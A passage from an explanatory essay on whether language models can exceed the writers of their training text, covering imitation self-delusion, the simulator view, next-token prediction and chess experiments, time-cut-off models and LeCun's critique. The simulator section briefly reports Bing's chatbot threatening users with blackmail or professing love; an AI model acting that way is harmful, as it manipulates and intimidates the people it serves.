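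Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then played 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it moved to the best machine in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the result. The expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 when it is the best as when another machine is, and a loss on machine 3 is a third as likely. A model that picks machine 3, loses, and counts both as evidence therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, raising its probability from 20% to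 33%. The correct update, which ignores the choice, lowers it to about 8%.

This failure appears after a single action, unlike errors that build up over a long text. According to Ortega and colleagues, this bias remains however expressive the model is and however much data it has, as long as the expert relied on something hidden.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but a base model receives both as tokens of the same kind. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined fast-food chatbot. It says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers when asked again.

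This error shrinks as the rest of the text reveals more about the hidden fact. If the notes also mention a rash that makes illness A 95% likely, the model picks X 95% of the time, and its sampled treatment is right in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. The model still predicts recovery with certainty, so its error is 9.5 percentage points instead of 50.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to what people ask of chatbots. A model is asked who wrote a research paper, lacks the information to answer, and guesses "Maxwell". Its input now includes a statement that Maxwell is the author, and people who write such statements usually know who the author is. Suppose 20 names are equally plausible and writers who name an author are right 95% of the time. The guess has a 5% chance of being right, but the model will continue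 the text as if the chance were 95%.

### Tests on small models, and two repairs

Douglas and colleagues tested the effect on a three-layer transformer, a small version of the network used in language models. They trained it on games in which an expert sets 15 switches to open a padlock. Part of the code stayed the same in every game, but the correct setting for the last five switches changed each time. The experts knew this setting, but the model did not have access to it. Because the experts always set those switches correctly on the first try, the model learned to expect the lock to open once it had set them itself. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true outcomes was 1.386.

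The model then received further training on its own games, each labelled with whether the lock had opened. This corrected the model's expectation of success, reducing the gap to 0.177, but its rate of finding the right code barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, in which the hidden fact is who is acting. They imagine a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the training games come from players who choose at random, one game in eight is a win with three diamonds and two in eight are wins that began with hearts. A perfect predictor that continues a game marked as won will therefore start with hearts two thirds of the time and win only two thirds of its games. But if it started with diamonds, the prompt would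 make it choose diamonds twice more and win for certain. Most players in the training data who started with diamonds went on to lose, and the predictor chooses its first card as if it would continue the way they did. The chess prompt "This is a game which white wins" has the same weakness.

Training on the model's own winning games gradually fixes this. In the card game, each round doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the best possible policy. They also tried it on noughts and crosses, with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games and prompted to win against a random opponent. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds, counting a draw as half a win.

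Ortega and colleagues propose a different repair, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact watches the model. If the model writes X for a patient with illness B, the expert reveals that she would have chosen Y, and the loss depends on the probability the model had assigned to Y. The case then continues with X, so the model is trained on what X does to patients who may have either illness. It learns to predict a 50% chance of recovery.

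An archive of old notes can't replace this expert. If the model writes X where the doctor gave Y, the archive doesn't show what X would have done to that patient. A note about another patient who received X doesn't help, because that patient had illness A. Ortega and colleagues say it is an open problem to learn to act correctly from such archives alone.

Both repairs depend on information from outside the model. If someone adds the clinic model's notes to the corpus without checking whether the patients recovered, the next model will be trained on even more notes in which the treatment always works. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on such text "will only confirm the model's biases".

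There is much less evidence about full-scale language models. The fast-food conversation is imagined, the Maxwell example is an illustration, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on large models to future work. The theory shows that hallucinations, which are plausible false statements by a model, can arise this way, but not what share of them do.

### The model as a simulator

A third answer is that a language model is a simulator of many kinds of writer. The idea goes back to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop it for chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They define the simulator as the base model together with sampling and a user interface, and call the characters it produces simulacra.

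Shanahan and colleagues start with the simpler idea that the chatbot plays the role of the helpful assistant described in its hidden opening. The conversation then adds to that description, so users can lead the chatbot into a different role, intentionally or not. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing reported that its chatbot had threatened them with blackmail or claimed to love them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are familiar characters in the training text.

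Because a language model doesn't study one part in advance, as an actor does, Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare it to a performer in improvised theatre. At each point, many characters fit the text so far, some more probable than others. The researchers call this range of characters a superposition, and each new token narrows it.

The game of 20 questions illustrates the difference between predicting a writer and imitating one. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A player who had really chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

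The hidden illness in the clinic corresponds to the object in this game. Before the model samples a treatment, its probabilities cover both doctors who saw illness A and doctors who saw illness B. After it writes X, they cover only doctors who saw illness A. The same calculation produced the self-delusion, but it does no harm in a game or a story. The simulator account also explains why the model's notes sound confident, since the model is playing a doctor who has seen a test result even though no such result exists.

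Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea to false statements more generally. People say false things because they are mistaken, because they want to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. In their view, only the last applies literally to a chatbot, since it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, though it can play a character who has them. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model states that France are the champions. It is giving the answer a helpful, knowledgeable person would have given in 2018, the year France won.

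The simulator account distinguishes the system from the character whose words appear on the screen, which the terms "predictor" and "imitator" both fail to do. The question "does it know which illness the patient has?" can have different answers for the two. The character writes as someone who knows, while the network's probabilities were evenly split until the program sampled a treatment.

### Objections to the simulator account

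Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator" because a model trained to predict a process doesn't have to run it. He is partly talking about something different from Shanahan and colleagues. A network that outputs probabilities of ½ and ½ is not behaving like any of the doctors, each of whom was certain. Text that a particular doctor might have written appears only when a program samples from these probabilities. "Simulator" therefore suits the network and the sampling program together, while the network alone is better called a "predictor".

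The word "simulator" may also be a new name for an older concept. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* translates it as "generative model", an older term from theories that describe the brain as a prediction machine.

A more serious problem is that role play can explain almost any output. Shanahan and colleagues write that confident falsehoods have various causes but can all be "fruitfully understood in terms of role-play". A chatbot can be said to play an expert when it answers correctly and someone out of date or careless when it doesn't, so the explanation doesn't predict which answer it will give. The account by Ortega and colleagues is easier to refute, because it predicts overconfidence where the writers relied on hidden facts, and less of it where the text reveals those facts. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan modestly describes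 the role-play view as a way to use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity".

A chatbot's behavior can do harm even if it is role play. Shanahan and colleagues accept that if a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". Their account concerns base models, which have not been trained with rewards.

It is also unclear whether the characters exist inside the network in any form. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on this, but Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text, and that these inferred states influence what the model writes much as a person's own states influence what they say. He presents this as an ideal that existing models approach only in some cases.

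### Behaviour that would tell the three apart

A researcher can use a model's probabilities to tell a predictor from an imitator that only has to pass as human. On the careless forum, the imitator could write Canberra every time and still pass, but a predictor has to give Sydney a probability that matches how often the posters wrote it. The test is to compare the model's probabilities with the frequencies of human answers on many prompts where those frequencies are known.

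Regenerating a reply, as in the game of 20 questions, tests whether a system imitates one particular writer who has already decided on an answer. Such an imitator would name the same object every time. But the test only works if the text doesn't already contain the object. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could write down its object in a hidden monologue, which would give it something to be consistent with. A program that always takes the most probable token would also give the same answer each time, without the model having chosen an object in advance.

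A researcher can use the clinic example to test whether a model has learned how treatments work or only what notes look like. A base model can't tell its own "Gave X." from a doctor's, because the two inputs are identical. But the researcher can add a sentence saying that the test result was lost and that someone tossed a coin to choose the treatment. A model that has learned from other text how illnesses, treatments and coin tosses work should then lower the probability of recovery to ½, while one that has learned only the usual form of a note will keep predicting recovery.

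Predictors and simulators are harder to tell apart. If a perfect predictor's probabilities match the corpus, text sampled from it has the same distribution as text from a perfect simulator, so no test on that text can distinguish them. A researcher has to look inside the network for separate representations of the characters and check whether changing one changes the predictions.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes such an experiment with a transformer that predicts sequences involving interacting agents. As its predictions improved, the transformer developed separate internal representations of each agent's beliefs. The researchers replaced these beliefs with ones taken from a different sequence. The altered transformer predicted the next token of that other sequence almost as well as an unaltered transformer predicts the next token of the sequence it is given. Mixing the old and new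 beliefs gave predictions in between. This is evidence that a network trained only to predict can keep track of several agents and use what it infers about each. The researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what the beliefs should be, but nobody can do this for the characters in a novel or the doctors who wrote a set of notes.

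## How models compare with the writers of their text in experiments

Yudkowsky's argument does not settle whether any real model has outperformed the people who wrote its training text. The answer depends on the measure. A model may predict the next word better than people do and still write worse than they do. It may also play better chess than every player in its data without finding a move that none of them would have played.

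### People against models at guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models directly. The study paid 60 people to guess tokens in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each player read the start of a passage, typed the token that seemed most likely to come next, and saw the right answer before guessing the next one. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

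These were base models, so post-training can't explain the result. Some of the gap between models and people exists because people aren't used to predicting word fragments. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. But this also removed many rare names, which models may predict better than people do.

The first game counts right answers, while the loss scores probabilities. A second game therefore estimated people's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 players saw two candidates at a time, the real token and one proposed by GPT-2, and said how likely each was. Because a person's probabilities have to add up to 1, such comparisons are enough in principle to work out h(y), the person's probability for the true token y:

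h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and the researchers estimated it from a small sample. By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is weaker evidence than the first game's because it rests on 120 contexts, players could choose only among 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Someone with excellent English still gets a poor score if they say 99% when 90% would be right.

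*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects that models may outperform people because they store more general knowledge. The result still holds as a comparison on the training task, since the loss rewards remembering the name of a small town as much as following an argument, but the objection limits what one can infer about reasoning. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherently than GPT-2 despite predicting worse. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that predicting and writing are different tasks, but it also shows that a model can be superhuman at the first and poor at the second. The players were also predicting other people's text, and the author of a passage would presumably have done much better.

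### Chess models that beat their players

In chess, a model's playing strength can be measured separately from its loss. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text gave the moves and the result, but not the board or the rules. The models had no post-training and did no search. With nearly deterministic sampling, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, above every player in their training data. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't surpass its players.

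The improvement depends on the sampling temperature, a number τ that controls how strongly the program favors probable tokens. In the usual definition, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at temperatures close to 0 the program almost always picks the most probable token.

Suppose that 100 players face the same position and 40 of them find the best move. In one case, the other 60 make independent errors, and six bad moves get ten players each. In the other case, all 60 fall for the same bad move. A model that matches the players will choose the best move with these probabilities:

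| Temperature | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

Sampling from the model at low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players in its training data. When the players make different mistakes, the votes against the best move are split and it wins, but a mistake they share wins instead.

At temperature 1 there is no such gain. If every player is equally likely to have produced the move in each position, the model's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. The average quality of its moves is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this even for a model with unlimited data.

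To find where the gain came from, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to judge the moves of the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different places.

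Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but 1500 players don't resemble 2000 players in this way. This explanation is plausible but not established. The moves in the higher-rated games did vary less, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, which leaves out most of the middle game.

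Even the improved model would lose more games than it won against the weakest Stockfish setting in the test. This is consistent with the commenter titotal's prediction that a GPT trained on human chess would lose to Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Writers who know different things

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, as with Sydney, so a vote among them can give the wrong answer. A model can still surpass its writers if those who know a subject write about it more often. For example, if a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 10% of chemical ones, and a chemist is the reverse, each scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. If the lawyer wrote nine tenths of the legal text in the corpus and the chemist nine tenths of the chemical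 text, a model that matches the corpus will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even at temperature 1. If each had written half the text on each subject, the model would score 50%.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the general condition for two writers a and b. Let r be a writer's accuracy on a question and g the share of text on that question by that writer. The model can beat both writers only if the average of

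(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is positive. Half of this average is what the model gains over the mean of the two writers' scores. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for both subjects, which takes the model from 50% to 82%.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by inventing a network of facts about fictional people and places, having simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and training existing models on the paragraphs. In the first experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made errors about the rest independently of the other experts. With 100 experts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token, but stayed close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1. In the second experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, accuracy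 was nearly perfect, but it fell as the experts wrote more about facts they didn't know.

A third experiment tested a model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask for the capital of a person's country when one expert knew which country the person came from and another knew its capital. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge, a Llama model with a billion parameters correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for guessing from which names tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it correctly answered more than 60%, since each step was then something that one expert had written.

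This goes beyond a vote, because the correct answer to the combined question appears nowhere in the training text. However, the experts in this third experiment made no errors, and all the facts appeared in simple template sentences. Real writers choose their subjects for many reasons besides knowledge, and nobody has measured how strongly accuracy and frequency correlate on the web. Abreu and colleagues also leave out the discovery of new skills.

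### Results that nobody had written yet

Yudkowsky's example of the results section suggests a harder test, in which a model has to forecast what an experiment found. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced one, BrainBench. Each item pairs a real abstract from a neuroscience journal with a copy with an altered finding. Experts pick the version they believe, and a model is counted as choosing the version with the lower perplexity. The models did better than the experts, and one with extra training on the neuroscience literature did better still.

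This scoring suits the question about pretraining unusually well because it uses the model's probabilities for text, so the model doesn't need to be able to answer questions. But choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than proposing the result. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so a model can evidently do well without following a study from its background through its methods to its finding. The test may measure how well a model recognizes findings that fit patterns in the literature. That skill is useful, and the experts may lack it, but it doesn't necessarily require understanding the experiment.

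Studies that tested finished assistants have had mixed results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, compared forecasts with the real effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the outcomes of AI research ideas, even with a program that retrieved papers for them. All of these models had been through post-training, so these results don't directly measure what next-token prediction teaches.

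A forecaster also has to recognise which results are predictable. *SciPredict* (2026) tested frontier models on experiments in the natural sciences, with web search switched off. Human experts were right on 80% of the questions they had judged feasible to predict and 5% of those they had judged infeasible. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this human advantage in telling the two kinds of question apart, and the models showed no comparable ability.

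Further training can supply some of what models lack. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026) asked models how likely scientific hypotheses were to be supported. Half of the hypotheses in the test were. Without extra training, the models' average stated probability differed from this rate, and they used only a handful of values. Post-training with a score that rewards honest probabilities improved their calibration, bringing stated probabilities closer to how often hypotheses were supported, and made them better at ranking the hypotheses. Before this training, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons at length did better than the version that answers immediately, but afterwards the difference disappeared.

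*Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the outcomes of real events. The training score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which has the same form as the next-token loss, with an event in place of a token. On 500 constructed questions and 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model beat both the original model and larger models without this training. The gain came from learning what happened rather than what people wrote. A deployed system's strong forecasting score could therefore come as much from this kind of training as from pretraining.

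### Models whose text stops in 1913 or 1930

Researchers can ensure that a model has not read about an event by training it from scratch on older text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does this with Polish text from before 1918. It also describes several earlier projects, including ChronoGPT, a series of models with a cut-off for every year from 1999 to 2024. Their makers wanted forecasts that could not simply repeat text about the outcome.

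Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They calculated its loss on each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. They measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

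Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in loss when they tested TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1913, on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on text about the whole period, the loss stayed flat or fell slightly towards the present. The comparison is necessary because later events involve new names and words, which could raise the loss even if the model predicted the course of history correctly. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, also says that a rise means little without a control model.

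The curves show that these models didn't predict the later twentieth century in any detail, but not whether they predicted it better or worse than their writers did. Much of what happened after 1930 was unpredictable from anything written by then, so even the best possible predictor would have had a higher loss. A fair comparison would score the models and forecasts published at the time on the same events, which neither project did.

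When asked about the future, talkie gives answers that sound like its sources. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. This is an anecdote about the conversational version, which had post-training. It is also strange, because Levine and colleagues found that talkie can give some details of that war, which it learned from later text that their filter missed.

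Leaks of this kind are hard to prevent. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced an answer TypewriterLM gave about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year its first volume appeared. At most 0.9% of the dated models' answers about events after their cut-offs showed real knowledge, even under lenient scoring, but a single leaked fact could be mistaken for a remarkable prediction.

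Levine and colleagues also tested whether such models could learn to program, which nobody in 1930 could have written about. They put a few examples of Python functions in the prompt and gave the models 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than equally large ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that shifts each letter of a message five places forward, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. The model had learned something general enough to apply to a notation absent from its training text, but this result is far from showing that it surpassed its writers.

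### Which stage of training deserves the credit

The dated models also show how much post-training can change a test score. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues asked them about events that happened before their cut-offs. An answer passed the lenient standard if it gave correct information beyond what was in the question, and the strict standard if it also gave the right year.

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
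|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| talkie, after post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on about 1,000 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |

A thousand tuning examples could hardly have taught TypewriterLM about so many more events. It must have learned most of them in pretraining, and tuning made it answer the question instead of continuing the text. The larger gain for talkie is harder to interpret, because its post-training used encyclopedias and conversations with a modern Claude model. A base model's low score can therefore understate what it learned in pretraining, and tuning may raise the score partly by teaching the model new things.

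The record mathematics scores of 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. The strongest systems now solve problems that most people who write about mathematics could not, so a system that starts from human text can exceed the level of its typical writer. But these systems have also had post-training, some of it with rewards for correct answers, and they can reason at length before they answer. They may have learned the methods in pretraining and learned to use them reliably in later training, or the rewards may have produced methods that the base model didn't have. To find out which, researchers would need to give the base model the same problems, worked examples that show what kind of answer to write, and as many reasoning tokens as the finished system gets.

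## LeCun's claim that text alone does not teach how the world works

The models trained on old text could learn only what people had written down by 1913 or 1930. Yann LeCun thinks every language model has a limit of this kind, because people never write down most of what they know about the physical world. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs, a company that builds a different kind of system. He has promoted prediction as a way of learning for many years, and objects only to learning about the world by predicting words.

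### What LeCun has said since 2022

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun called the information about the world in text "tiny compared to what we need to know". As an example, he said everybody knows that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a future "GPT 5000" would therefore never learn it.

His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which followed in June 2022, proposes a machine that learns how the world works mostly by watching it and uses that knowledge to plan its actions. LeCun writes that much of human common sense appears in no text, so the common sense of language models is shallow. Two months later, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the argument for general readers in *AI And The Limits Of Language*, an essay in Noema magazine. They describe language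 as a narrow channel that works between people because listeners already understand the world, and they say a system trained on language alone might explain long division and still be unable to do it.

In March 2023, LeCun argued in a debate at New York University that language models need sensory grounding, meaning a connection between words and what the senses deliver. He wrote on one of his slides that autoregressive language models are doomed and cannot be made factual. The marketing news site PPC Land reported the same words, "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", from a seminar he gave at the university on 10 September 2025, so his judgment predates the models of 2025.

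Fridman interviewed LeCun again in 2024. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* has the full text, and the post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes it at length and checks some of the figures. LeCun said "probably yes" when asked whether a machine could build a world model by prediction, but "most probably no" when asked whether it could do so by predicting words. His reason was that language carries too little information. In a talk in Paris, he said that scaling up language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes that talk as essentially identical to one he gave in New York in April 2025.

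LeCun has kept this position since he left Meta. In July 2026, he told an audience in Paris that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His most detailed recent account is *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google.

### Four claims and a concession

These statements contain four claims, and each could be true without the others:

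- Text carries only a small part of what people know about the world.
- Fluent writing makes people overestimate what a model knows.
- Language models lack a world model. LeCun defines this, in a talk quoted by Brown University (2026), as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state.
- A system that learns about the world should predict abstract representations of it, and leave out details that nobody could predict.

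The warning about fluency is fair. A model that assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Sydney" as Australia's capital will sometimes write that answer, and it will read as smoothly as "Canberra". Fluency can therefore mislead readers, but a fluent system may also have learned a great deal about the world.

LeCun wants a world model because it makes planning possible. A system that can predict the results of its actions can compare several plans before it acts. He told Manyika that a pure language model does no such search. He added that some systems have a language model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, but that these are "no longer pure LLMs". By this definition, his claim applies mostly to base models and simple chatbots, and less to the strongest systems of 2026, which reason at length before they answer.

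LeCun also claims that such models "cannot be made factual". His reason on the slide is that errors accumulate with every token. In 2024, he gave another reason, arguing that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest are so varied that no training set covers them, and the model will answer those with nonsense. He repeated this argument to Manyika. It is a prediction about unusual questions, so a model could be right nearly all the time in ordinary use without refuting it.

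LeCun concedes much more to language models on tasks where answers can be checked. He told Manyika that if a model writes a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, and the system can then rate its own outputs during training. According to Dina, he also accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't contradict his view, since he expects machines to do well at tasks like these and badly at clearing a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can learn in one go.

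### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun supports the claim about text with a calculation. In the 2024 interview, he put the training text of a language model at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries some 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has then received about 50 times as much data as the model. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* points out that another estimate of the nerve's capacity is ten times lower. LeCun's slides of September 2025, as PPC Land reports them, are in line with the lower estimate. They give 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the language model, which reduces the child's advantage from a factor of 50 to about 1.2. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says only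 that the child has seen as much data as the biggest language model.

A slightly larger corpus would refute the argument if it depended on these totals. At three bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's larger training run already come to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn. A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes at the lower rate and learns almost nothing, because each moment is predictable from the one before. Text is repetitive too, as a commenter on the *Highlights* post notes, and neither of LeCun's figures corrects for repetition. Nobody has measured how much unpredictable and useful information each source contains.

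The calculation therefore gives LeCun's claim little support. His argument is stronger when it is about the kind of information children receive. A child sees thousands of cups tip over, each from the first wobble to the spill, while a writer who mentions a spilled cup gives it one sentence and leaves the reader to imagine the rest. LeCun says sight is not essential, because blind children get the same kind of information through touch.

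### The object on the pushed table

LeCun's prediction about the table was definite enough to test, and it was wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions a year after LeCun had ruled it out. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview, because OpenAI says that most of its pretraining text ended in September 2021, four months before the interview.

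The premise was wrong as well. Whether the object moves with the table depends on how hard someone pushes the table. Friction can accelerate the object by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between object and table and g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.3, the object stays in place on the table up to an acceleration of 2.9 metres per second squared and slips above that. Physics textbooks set this problem, often with a crate on the back of a truck. A model can also learn the fact without reading an explanation, from many texts that take it for granted, such as a story in which someone carries in a tray with the glasses still on it.

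In the 2024 interview, LeCun spoke of "more complex scenarios" that a language model may never have encountered. This version of his claim is more plausible but harder to test. A critic can always answer a success by proposing a harder case, so a fair test needs questions fixed in advance.

Freethink described one such question in 2024, from a benchmark called SimpleBench. Someone puts a tomato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down to look at its underside, turns it back and counts the vegetables on top. The answer is zero, but language models of the time often got questions like this wrong. The wrong answers show that a model can have the relevant fact and not use it. A model that misses the question may still answer correctly when asked directly what happens to a tomato on an upturned plate. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

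### Bender and Koller's octopus

LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more radical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that no amount of text would be enough because of what meaning is.

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to achieve by using those expressions. These intents usually concern something outside language. A model trained to predict text receives only the expressions, so they conclude that it cannot learn the intents.

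In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in one speaker's place. It handles small talk without trouble. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon when all she has is some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

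Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help similar to the islander's, and its replies were fluent but useless. Today's assistants would give her sensible advice, partly because a web corpus contains hunting manuals, park notices and survivors' accounts, while the octopus has read only the chat of two islanders. So the octopus fails partly because its corpus is small, but the argument about meaning was not supposed to depend on corpus size.

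Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenge the definition itself in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is what it is because of its role among letters, payments and post offices. A model can learn those relations from text.

In a stricter example, Bender and Koller also imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, without any compiler, inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. They consider this plainly unfair, because nothing in the code shows what the commands do. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues mathematically examined a related case in which the code can contain assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value. In simple languages, where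 an expression has the same value everywhere, a learner can use assertions to work out which expressions are equivalent. When the value depends on context, this can become impossible to compute.

Natural-language text contains many such statements. Someone who writes that a litre of water weighs a kilogram has connected two expressions through a fact about the world. Bender and Koller are right that prediction alone never attaches a word to an object. But most questions people type into a chatbot call for an answer in words, and the relations between words may be enough to produce one. Researchers can examine how well a network learns those relations.

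### Boards and maps inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a transformer on lists of moves, with one token for each square a player can choose. The training data did not include the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and trained a model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

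The researchers then trained a probe, a small network that reads a fact from another network's internal activity. From the trained transformer's activity, the probe could tell whether each square on the board was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%. Next, they altered the activity so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour. The transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. This shows that the transformer uses the information and doesn't just contain it.

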